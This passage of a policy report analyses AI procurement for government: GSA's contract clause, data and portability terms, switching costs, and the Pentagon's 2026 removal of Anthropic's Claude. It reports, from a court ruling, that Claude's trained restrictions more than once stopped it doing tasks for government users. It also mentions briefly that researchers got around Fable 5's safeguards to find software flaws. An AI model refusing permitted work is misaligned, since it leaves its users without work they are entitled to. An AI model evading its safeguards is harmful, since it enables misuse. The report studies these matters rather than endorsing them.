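| Foreign AI | Banned | Some requirements on foreign control, which suppliers need not pass down for fully open models |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and avoid "ideological dogmas" | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
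| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, after termination for breaking the neutrality principles | At most 25 per cent of the affected order, after termination for cause |

Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable, even among GSA's earlier critics. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT calling the text "a significant improvement". The title comes from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who was relieved that GSA had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement she considered technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop it altogether because an executive order still obliges agencies to buy only models that follow the principles. Suppliers must still document their testing against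 the principles on request.

The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject a supplier whose content they disliked. Anex-Ries thought the shorter text reduced the room for such pressure but did not remove it. A benefits office needs the same broad testing right for its own purposes, and fewer companies may be willing to grant it if officials use it to punish suppliers for political reasons.

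### Responsibility for another company's model

The benefits office may have a contract only with the case management supplier that sells the assistant, but also depend on a second company that runs the language model and a third that provides the servers. CGP (2026), a coalition of government suppliers, told GSA that most contractors are like the case management supplier, in that they use or integrate a model that someone else owns. According to the coalition, such a contractor cannot guarantee that the model is neutral, stop the model owner's staff from reading content, or force the owner to disclose the model's intermediate steps.

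Palantir made the same objection more bluntly, calling it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform provider should answer for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely and argued that the agency had no independent authority to make a government-wide one. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, was worried about model publishers. The publisher of a model that anyone can download may never see government data and may not know that an agency uses its work. Microsoft also objected to how the draft treated third-party and open models, and later declined to comment on the final clause.

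GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Under the final clause, suppliers pass the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. This addresses part of the complaint from PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, that the earlier terms were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. The main supplier remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its subcontractors.

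This division seems fair. Palantir can choose which models to offer, test them and bargain for notice of changes, even though it cannot control how another company's model behaves. The benefits office can do none of this because it has no contract with the model's owner. If the office's supplier were not responsible either, a caseworker who found a serious fault would have nobody to hold to account.

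Open models offer a different kind of independence. An agency that downloads a model can run it on its own servers and keep the same version after the supplier withdraws it. More than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, said in a July letter that open models help users avoid lock-in. Under GSA's final clause, suppliers need not pass down the foreign-control requirements for models whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, but they must do so for open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Many popular "open" models are open-weight models. GSA has reason to be cautious about them, because outsiders cannot inspect their training data. Running any model in-house also takes engineers, whom many agencies lack.

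### Owning the data and keeping it out of training

The March draft defined government data broadly, to include prompts, instructions, uploaded documents, the system's answers, corrections and logs. For the benefits office, the corrections may be the most useful. If caseworkers review 4,000 flagged claims a year and reject one flag in ten, with reasons, the office will have a record of 1,200 of the system's mistakes after three years. It could then test a rival's system on the same claims and count how many that system gets right.

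Legal ownership doesn't help much if the supplier holds the only copy. The definition is also open to dispute. GSA's final version excludes "technical system-level generated information" and the supplier's "Background Data", meaning proprietary material it developed before or independently of the contract. A supplier could claim to own the cut-off for a "high" score, even if the office spent months adjusting it. The contract should therefore list such settings by name.

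Customised models are harder still, because an adapted model often consists of adjustments to the base model and can't run without it. In March, GSA wanted the government to own any version of a model that a supplier had adapted for it, while the supplier kept the base model. Under those terms, the office could own three years of adjustments and be unable to use them if it lost access to the base model.

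The March draft also required the supplier to delete all the government's data and customised models, including backups, when the contract ended, unless the government told it otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but an office that had not yet exported its logs would lose the evidence it needed for appeals. A safer term would let the supplier delete the data only after the office had loaded its copy elsewhere and confirmed in writing that the copy was complete.

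Limits on training with government data protect both claimants and competition. If the supplier trains its commercial products on 200,000 households' files, private details could end up in a system that other customers use. The supplier would also learn things about housing claims that no rival could, which would make it harder to beat in the next round of bidding. The March draft banned such training and barred suppliers from using government data to guide their sales strategy.

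A ban of this kind is difficult to enforce because an agency usually can't see what a supplier trains on. Suppliers can also learn a lot without opening any files. For example, a sudden rise in searches about evictions in one district may reveal where investigators are working. Tillipman proposed that GSA ask whether information exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer this from many records even if no single record shows it. The final clause defines "government usage context" in nearly the same terms.

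Strict limits on data use make it harder for suppliers to improve their products. Under the March draft, the supplier could not use feedback that contained government data to improve its product for others. If the benefits office reported the five-payday error with the cleaner's payslips attached, the supplier could fix the fault in that office's system but could not use the payslips to improve the version that 20 other offices used. The office could avoid this problem by describing the error with invented figures. Tillipman told Will that the government was still struggling to protect its information without making products worse or driving suppliers away.

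The final clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, including click-wrap terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button. Otherwise, a caseworker who clicked "I agree" after an update could appear to accept terms that no contracting officer had seen and that allowed new uses of claimants' data.

### An export that another system can read

For portability, the March draft required tools to export all government data in open formats such as JSON or XML, which most software can read. The export had to include conversation histories and uploaded files, and to preserve the links between records so that another system could rebuild them. Without those links, a file of 200,000 claims and another of 600,000 payslips would be almost useless, because nothing would show which payslips belong to which claim.

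Other parts of the draft were too broad to enforce. It barred suppliers from using proprietary technologies or formats that "create vendor dependencies", though almost any commercial AI product creates some dependency. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to revise both the portability terms and the duty to give notice of changes. The draft also let an agency and a supplier revise the terms on data ownership, privacy, portability and model changes when placing an individual order. This flexibility suits a small tool that holds little data, but it also lets a supplier ask a hurried official to give up the terms that would let the agency switch suppliers.

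Even after a perfect export, the office has to test and rewrite the instructions that staff wrote for the old language model, because they may produce worse results with a new one. The best way to check that an export works is to rehearse it every year. For example, the office could export 500 claims, load them into an empty database, and ask a caseworker to reconstruct ten decisions from start to finish. If the rehearsal shows that payslips have lost their dates, the office can demand a repair while it is still paying the supplier.

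### Testing a system that keeps changing

GSA's March draft gave the government the right to run automated tests on the live system at any time, with its own questions, and required the supplier to provide the tools to do so. The tests counted as government data, so the government did not have to show them to the supplier. The final clause keeps the right to run automated assessments.

BSA wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". The complaint is reasonable, since suppliers can't prepare for a standard they have never seen or easily challenge a result they can't examine. But if a supplier has the test questions, it can tune its product to answer them, and the score will be a poor measure of how the product handles real claims. The benefits office could publish what it tests and the pass mark, share 100 sample claims, and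 keep the other 1,900 secret. After a failure, it could release enough of the secret claims for the supplier to find the fault, then replace them with new ones.

An automated test can show that the assistant misreads weekly wages, but not whether caseworkers notice the mistake or whether the supplier's staff have been reading claimants' files. The office needs to plant its own errors to check the caseworkers, and it needs access to records to check the supplier's staff. If the supplier charges by usage, the office also needs free or capped test runs, because otherwise more careful checking costs it more.

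Test results go out of date when the supplier changes the model. The final clause gives suppliers seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases biased output, weakens safety limits, or makes the answers less accurate or truthful. If the assistant handles 100,000 claims a year, an office that learned of a fault on the seventh day would have to re-examine about 1,900 claims. The delay could be longer, because a supplier has to notice the deterioration before reporting it. In the March draft, the seven days began only when the supplier identified the change.

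The supplier is also the first to judge whether a change is material. An update might improve average accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent while doubling the errors for people with weekly pay. The supplier may see this as an improvement and have no reason to send a notice. The benefits office would be safer if it received notice of every version change and each log entry included a version number. It could then work out for itself when the errors rose.

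The March draft had a more useful term for planned replacements. It required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major change, or 15 days before a minor one. The office could run its 2,000 test claims through both models, then compare them on recent live claims. If the models gave different results on 150 of 5,000 live claims, caseworkers would need to examine only those 150 to find out which model was better. Thirty days is enough for this work if the tests already exist and somebody is free to run them. An office that starts writing tests when the notice arrives probably won't finish them before the old model is withdrawn.

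### Prices and the cost of leaving

The March draft left pricing to each deal. It also did not treat token counts and processing times as government data if they revealed nothing about the government's work. A benefits office needs those figures to forecast its bill and compare suppliers. It should ask for a monthly report of usage by function, so that it can see whether a higher bill comes from more claims or from an assistant that now uses fifty times as many tokens per claim.

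A useful price term also covers what happens after the discount ends. The office can ask for a renewal price, a limit on yearly increases, and separate prices for exports, test runs and extra storage. Suppliers may charge more at the start for these terms because they don't know what computing will cost in three years. The higher price can still be a good bargain. An office that starts at £150,000 a year with a 5 per cent limit on yearly increases will pay at most about £182,000 in the fifth year, while one that starts at £100,000 without a limit can't know what it will pay by then.

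GSA's clause gives agencies limited help with the cost of leaving a supplier. Under the final version, a supplier may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to a quarter of the value of the affected order if an agency ends the contract for cause. On a £400,000 order, the office could recover at most £100,000, so if removing the old system costs £250,000, it has to find the other £150,000. The clause does not cover an office that leaves because the price has doubled or a rival is better, which are the ordinary reasons for changing supplier.

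The March draft did not require a departing supplier to keep its system running while the replacement was introduced, or to explain the system to the next supplier. The office should add both duties to its contract and set a price for them. It might reserve six months of parallel running at the existing rate and 200 hours of engineers' time. If the contract requires only "reasonable assistance", the two sides will have to agree on what is reasonable when the supplier has just lost a customer. The office should also be able to use these terms whatever its reason for leaving, because a political dispute can end a supplier relationship too, as happened at the Pentagon in 2026.

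### A screen that helps the caseworker

Contracts can also improve human oversight directly, because the supplier designs the screen the caseworker uses. The March draft required suppliers to give the government a way to oversee the system, intervene and trace what it did. The system had to summarise its intermediate steps, explain why it sent a task to one model instead of another, and link to the documents it used, with relevant excerpts. For the cleaner's claim, an excerpt from the payslips would have shown the caseworker the five pay dates.

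The summary of steps deserves less trust than the excerpt, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it reached the answer. A caseworker can check an excerpt against the payslip, but she has no such record for checking the summary.

Every bidder can easily accept general wording about oversight, so it does little to distinguish good products from bad ones. A tender for the benefits office could instead set requirements that caseworkers can test before the office chooses a winner.

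| Wording that every bidder can accept | Wording that the office can test |
|---|---|
| The system supports human oversight | The screen shows declared income, reported income and a link to each source |
| Results are explainable | In a trial, caseworkers find at least 70 of 100 planted errors in the time they will have at work |
| Users can override results | Rejecting a recommendation takes no more steps than accepting it |
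| The system keeps an audit trail | The log records the model version, the documents the caseworker opened and her decision, and the office can export it |

A supplier could fairly object to the planted-error requirement because the result depends on the caseworkers as well as the product. The office can reduce this problem by having the same caseworkers use every bidder's screen, in a random order and with different claims for each, and comparing the bidders' results with each other. This adds perhaps two weeks to a purchase, which is a small delay for a system that can stop people's housing payments but would be excessive for a translation tool.

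### Relying on the supplier's own figures

A model clause takes effect only if the contract includes it. Contracting staff can copy standard wording in minutes, but they may have nobody to help them write a more specific term, such as one on error rates for weekly-paid claimants. Standard provisions on termination or breach can still be useful when an AI system fails, but they don't give an office the system's logs or test results. A precise clause that gives the office access to every log could be more useful than several vague ones on transparency.

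When contracts lack specific terms, agencies often rely on what suppliers report about themselves. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local public agencies that began in San José, California, offers a fact sheet for suppliers to complete, with questions about training data, performance and bias. The form is inexpensive, makes products easier to compare, and lets a small town ask questions its own staff might not have thought of. However, the supplier chooses the tests and the people it tests on. A supplier could truthfully report 94 per cent accuracy on salaried claimants, but an office whose claimants include thousands of seasonal workers would learn little from that figure.

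Hospitals encountered this problem with an early warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells patient records software, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in 2021 on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would succeed half the time. Epic had reported a figure of between 76 and 83 per cent, but they found 63 per cent. At a commonly used alert level, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18 per cent of all stays.

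The result comes from one hospital system and one version of the model, and Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model to their own patients before relying on it. But both the result and the objection are reasons to test locally. The researchers could check Epic's figures because they had the scores, the times the model produced them, and records of what later happened to each patient. A customer may not be able to do the same if the supplier of an early warning system controls the scores and the alert level. A benefits office should therefore make the supplier's fact sheet part of the contract, so that a false answer is a breach, and keep enough data to test the most important answers itself.

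### AI that arrives without a negotiation

Some AI reaches agencies without anyone discussing these terms. GAO reports that GSA itself received a chatbot it had not requested. If the benefits office gains a new feature this way, it may receive no documentation or test results, and the contract it signed years earlier probably has no terms on model changes. Caseworkers may be using the feature before the contract manager has heard of it.

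According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft exempted language models embedded in common products, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI in them. The clause does not apply to a contract if the agency doesn't require the AI function, use it, or let it process government data. This exception spares agencies from writing AI terms for features nobody uses. But staff can start using a feature later, and somebody then has to notice that the clause should apply. A simple contract term would prevent this by requiring the supplier to leave new AI features switched off until the agency approves them in writing. It would also delay useful improvements, so an agency might allow minor features automatically and require approval only for those that read claimants' data or suggest decisions.

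Free and discounted offers can also make agencies dependent on a supplier. In 2021, the White House asked technology companies to help improve the government's cybersecurity. According to a 2024 report by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, Microsoft gave agencies free upgrades to a more expensive bundle of security products for a limited time and sent consultants to install them. Once agencies had installed the products and trained their staff, switching would have been slow and costly, so many began paying when the free period ended. Former Microsoft employees told ProPublica that the company had expected this and had also wanted to displace competitors. Microsoft said its only aim had been to meet an urgent government request for better security.

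Both accounts could be true. Agencies did need better security, and a free upgrade was a quick way to get it. But they had less reason to compare suppliers when one product was free, and the least bargaining power when they had to start paying. GSA's OneGov discounts on AI create a similar risk, though GSA negotiates them openly and agencies know the end dates. If an office pays $1 for a year's use of an assistant and builds it into the processing of every claim, the supplier may be able to set almost any price for the second year.

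An agency that accepts a cheap trial should settle the later price and the export terms before caseworkers start using the tool. It should also limit how many processes depend on the tool until it has compared an alternative. In October 2026 GSA agreed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland company called (US)AI, which is separate from GSA's own USAi platform. Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that the company will discount licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. Those almost two years give an agency enough time to test the tool properly and run a competition, but an agency that does neither will be more dependent on the supplier in 2028 than it is now.

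### One contract for many buyers

In cooperative purchasing, one agency runs a competition and signs a master contract, and other agencies order from it without running their own. A town with 5,000 households and one purchasing officer can get a product in weeks instead of a year, at a price based on far more customers than the town has. The master contract may also be better than one the officer could write alone.

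Agencies that buy through another agency's contract also take on its omissions. If the lead agency bought an assistant to answer questions about library opening hours, its contract may not mention error rates, appeals or logs. A benefits office can still follow the purchasing rules and order the same product for housing claims. Its officials may also assume that the lead agency tested the product for more than library questions, when it did not. Before ordering, the office should ask for the original test results and check whether it can add its own terms.

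Copying can spread good terms just as quickly. GSA planned to add its new clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November 2026. One revision of the catalogue can affect many more purchases than training each contracting officer to write the terms. State and local governments can also buy technology through the catalogue, so GSA's choices matter to them too.

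Buying together saves money, but it also lets one supplier's mistake affect more claims, which is a less obvious risk. If 30 benefits offices each pay £150,000 a year for the same assistant, a 40 per cent discount saves them £1.8 million a year in total. But if each office handles 100,000 claims a year and the supplier releases a faulty update, the assistant will process almost 58,000 claims in the week before a notice is due. If the offices were divided equally among five suppliers, one faulty update would affect fewer than 12,000 claims in the same time.

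Five suppliers would also release about five times as many updates. If every update had the same chance of a fault, roughly the same number of claims would be affected over many years as with one supplier. With a single supplier, though, each fault would affect 30 offices at once, and they would all need extra caseworkers, the supplier's engineers and perhaps a replacement product. The offices also couldn't compare their results with those of a neighbour using a different system, so a shared error might take longer to notice.

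Separate purchasing is not better for everyone, however, because thirty offices with weak individual contracts could easily be worse off than if they shared one strong contract and a team of testers. As a compromise, the offices could jointly negotiate the same terms with two or three suppliers and let each office choose among them. They would give up part of the discount. If spending £300,000 of the £1.8 million saving kept a second supplier in use at several offices, the group would have a working alternative and could continually compare the suppliers. It could also install each update in one office before the other 29.

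## Replacing a supplier already in use

Offices that keep two or three suppliers on contract can switch to another if one fails or raises its prices. Switching can still take months, because an office has usually connected the first supplier's product to its other software, filled it with records and taught its caseworkers to rely on it. The Defense Department had to undo all of this in 2026, when it removed Claude, the AI models made by the American company Anthropic, from its classified systems.

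### What has to move

An agency can depend on outside companies for five parts of an AI system: the model, the platform that connects the model to the agency's work, the cloud servers, the data, and what staff know about using the system. A contract with a second model company directly replaces only the model.

| Layer | In the benefits office | Effect of a contract for a second model |
|---|---|---|
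| Model | The language model that summarises claims | The office may use another company's model |
| Platform | The case management software that selects documents, instructs the model and displays the answer | None, unless the software accepts the new model |
| Cloud | The servers, and the security approval for running the system on them | None, and the new model needs its own approval |
| Data | Claim histories, corrections, settings and logs | None, because the records stay where they are |
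| Staff knowledge | Caseworkers' experience of when the assistant goes wrong | Some of it goes out of date |

The Pentagon's main platform was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) found that Maven contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, but Reuters could not find out how long that would take.

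Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that a replacement would also have to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. She said that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

Kahn also expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after a switch. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who have used Claude for months know which answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The same could happen in the benefits office, where caseworkers might know that the old assistant miscounts months with five paydays, while the new one counts paydays correctly but overlooks a second earner in the household. The office should plant errors again in the first weeks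 after a switch, because the catch rate it measured with the old model may not hold for the new one.

An agency can become more dependent on the platform while it is removing a model. In March 2026, less than a month after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) relayed a report that Maven would become a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to adopt across the military. Palantir's Maven-related contracts were already potentially worth $1 billion or more. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff who build tools on Maven can now choose among several companies' models. That choice gives the Pentagon bargaining power over the model companies, but it would help little if Palantir doubled the price of Maven.

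A platform also limits what staff can do with any model. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, recently gained new models from leading companies. But in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. The time comparison is one person's impression, but adding another model would not have removed either restriction.

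### When a cheaper rival is not worth the move

Most agencies considering leaving a supplier are free to stay, so the decision depends partly on cost. Switching saves money only if the yearly saving, multiplied by the years in the new contract, exceeds the one-off cost of the move.

Suppose the benefits office pays £500,000 a year for case management software with AI built in, and a rival offers an equally good product for £400,000. The table gives an illustrative cost of switching, with staff time at £40 an hour as before.

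| Cost of switching | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Migrating data and settings | £150,000 | Eight years of claims, corrections and logs |
| Rebuilding connections | £300,000 | Links to payment, document and wage systems |
| Retesting | £80,000 | 2,000 test claims checked by hand |
| New security approval | £40,000 | Full review |
| Retraining | £80,000 | Two days' training for 20 caseworkers, who then work a fifth more slowly for three months |
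| Parallel running | £250,000 | Six months of the old system at its present price |
| Total | £900,000 | |

Over a three-year contract, the rival would save the office £300,000 in fees, but moving would cost £900,000, so the office stays. The present supplier can work this out too, and could charge up to £300,000 a year more than an equal rival before leaving became cheaper. In this case, that means a fee of up to £700,000 a year. If the office values money now above money later, and discounts at the 3.5 per cent a year the UK Treasury normally uses for public projects, the limit rises to about £321,000 a year more than the rival.

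A longer contract spreads the cost of switching. Over six years, the present supplier could charge only £150,000 a year more than the rival, but the office would have to commit to the rival for all six. If the rival contributed £300,000 to the cost of switching, the present supplier's premium over three years would fall to £200,000 a year, although the office might find the rival just as hard to leave later.

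Real suppliers rarely know a customer's switching cost this precisely, and some will charge less to protect their reputation. But the calculation shows why an office should prepare to leave even if it expects to stay. Suppose the office keeps its test claims up to date, rehearses its exports and documents every connection, and this cuts the cost of switching from £900,000 to £600,000. The most the supplier could charge above the rival's price then falls by £100,000 a year. If the supplier would otherwise have charged the maximum, the preparation is worth up to £300,000 over three years, even if the office never switches.

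The calculation leaves out harm to claimants. If the rival's product wrongly stopped 50 fewer housing payments a year, switching to it might save the office only a few thousand pounds in appeals, but it would also keep some of those 50 families from losing their homes. An office that compares only its own costs will therefore stay with a poor system longer than it should.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

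The Pentagon dropped Anthropic for reasons other than cost. Anthropic became the first AI company approved for the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, and in March 2026 it was still the only one whose models the military had deployed there. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* quotes a source who said the military used Claude mainly to sort and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

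The dispute was about how the military could use the models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use them for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted the contract to explicitly ban mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians, and that mass surveillance could violate civil rights. The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that concerned Anthropic, and that a private company should not put its own rules into the chain of command. The law can change or leave gaps that a contract could close, but a commander in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait for a supplier to interpret its terms.

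After talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The formal designation followed on 5 March. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work within the same period. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

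In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some parts of the military could act sooner. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the corps would not use Claude in Maven (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

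On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day period ended, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. By 12 October, Pentagon officials had confirmed that the department no longer used Anthropic's products.

### Three accounts of one migration

People close to the migration disagree about how it went. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarises a different account from the BBC's sources. Several of them said that Claude remained in use until early October, including for operations against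 Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them would be painful.

These accounts may be compatible, because Michael was talking about Maven, whereas the other account refers more generally to the military's main intelligence and data systems. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the last users of Claude were in the remaining 10 per cent, but not if they were using it in Maven. Staff can also count a system as moved when a new model becomes available in it, even though the old one is still switched on.

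Nobody in this dispute is a neutral witness. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, Sankar's company sells Maven, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. Michael also did not explain what his 90 per cent figure measured. If it was the share of systems moved, the remaining 10 per cent could include the most heavily used ones, because teams often move the easy systems first.

The claim of no operational impact is the hardest to assess. Michael said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Speed and popularity matter, but they don't measure how accurately a model interprets satellite images. To measure the effect, the Pentagon would need to give analysts similar tasks with the old and new models and compare the mistakes. It does not appear to have published such a comparison, or the cost of the migration.

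Even on the most favourable account, the whole removal took longer than 180 days. The Pentagon had a presidential order, and several large companies were competing to replace Claude. A benefits office would have far fewer systems to change and no classified networks, but it might have only one engineer.

Managing without any AI would have been much harder, judging by Sankar's description of the work. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for one day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If he is right, a commander who lost every model at once could not simply return to the old method, because the other 49 people would have moved to different jobs. Contracts with several model suppliers would help if the military lost one of them, but it would still depend on having some model available.

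### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated the company under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and failed to give it proper notice, and that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious". She also ruled for the government on some claims and stressed that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

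A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the other designation, two to one. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) The majority found ample support for the view that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

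Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The legal position could still change. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Neither ruling requires an agency to keep a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but it would do better to learn those terms earlier. A supplier can limit a product through the contract or through the model's training, and reading the contract will not reveal limits set in training. Before buying a model, the benefits office could test whether it refuses to summarise the most difficult claim files, including those that describe violence or threats of suicide. Some limits protect the public, so the office should find out the reason for a refusal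 before demanding its removal.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The Pentagon had months to move off Claude, but customers of two newer Anthropic models had no notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

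The government cited national security as its reason for the restrictions. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws, and possibly exploit them. Anthropic thought the method was too narrow to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and said other companies' models could find the same flaws without such a workaround. The restrictions ended on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 became widely available again, but that Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations with government approval.

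The order affected the government's own work. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the NSA was using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department called Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin treated the government's continuing interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The same facts also suggest the NSA had found no equally good substitute for some of its security work.

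Suppose the benefits office had built its claim summaries on Fable 5. It would have lost them for 18 days, during which about 4,900 of its 100,000 yearly claims would have arrived. If each summary saves six minutes, the office would have needed 490 extra hours of work, or about five more caseworkers for that period. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an office that had kept an older one set up and tested could have switched to it the next morning. Otherwise, the office would have had to decide which claims could wait.

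A second American supplier would have helped in this case, but it might not in the next one. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Nobody lost a model they already relied on, so the harm was smaller. But both cases resulted from US government decisions, and contracts with both companies protect an agency much better against a price rise than against such a decision. This matters most to agencies outside the United States, which the US government has less reason to exempt.

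### A planned exit in northern Germany

Many European officials already worried about this. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. The report still strengthened the case for software that European governments could control themselves.

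The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had begun planning such a move well before then. In April 2024 its government decided to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice, which anyone can use and modify without a licence fee, on about 30,000 official computers. It moved its email separately and finished transferring more than 40,000 mailboxes in October 2025. By December 2025 the state had switched almost 80 per cent of its workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice. The rest still used specialist software that depended on Word or Excel.

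The state expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off spending of €9 million that year. At that rate, the savings would cover the 2026 spending in a little over seven months, and the gross saving would be about €500 a year for each of 30,000 employees. But the €9 million excludes spending in earlier years, and probably also the hours staff lost learning new programs or repairing documents. Opposition politicians disputed that everyone could work properly on the converted computers. The €15 million was also a forecast, so the state's accounts for 2026 will be better evidence.

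Munich's move away from Microsoft shows that a successful replacement can still be reversed. The city moved about 15,000 computers to the free operating system Linux between 2004 and 2013, and calculated that it had saved more than €10 million compared with staying on Microsoft products. Staff complained about incompatible documents and slow support, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, at an expected cost of tens of millions of euros. Consultants had told the city that many of the problems came from how it organised its IT departments. New software from any supplier would not have fixed those problems.

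Neither case involved replacing an AI model, so the savings don't carry over to AI. Schleswig-Holstein's approach is more useful, as it handled email and office software as separate projects and left difficult applications until later. The Pentagon could not delay its difficult systems, because the deadline applied to nearly everything. A benefits office planning to leave its supplier could move letter translation first, then claim summaries, and change the scoring system only after comparing the old and new versions on a few thousand live claims.

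### Keeping several suppliers

Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because another company might take the lead in any month. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Having several models protects the Pentagon if one company falls behind, and lets staff match a model to a task.

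Using three suppliers instead of one also triples the cost of testing. If each supplier updates its model four times a year and each test run costs £4,000, the office spends £48,000 a year instead of £16,000. The office has to adjust its instructions for each model and teach caseworkers about three sets of typical mistakes. Caseworkers can use what they learn about a model only if they know which model wrote each summary.

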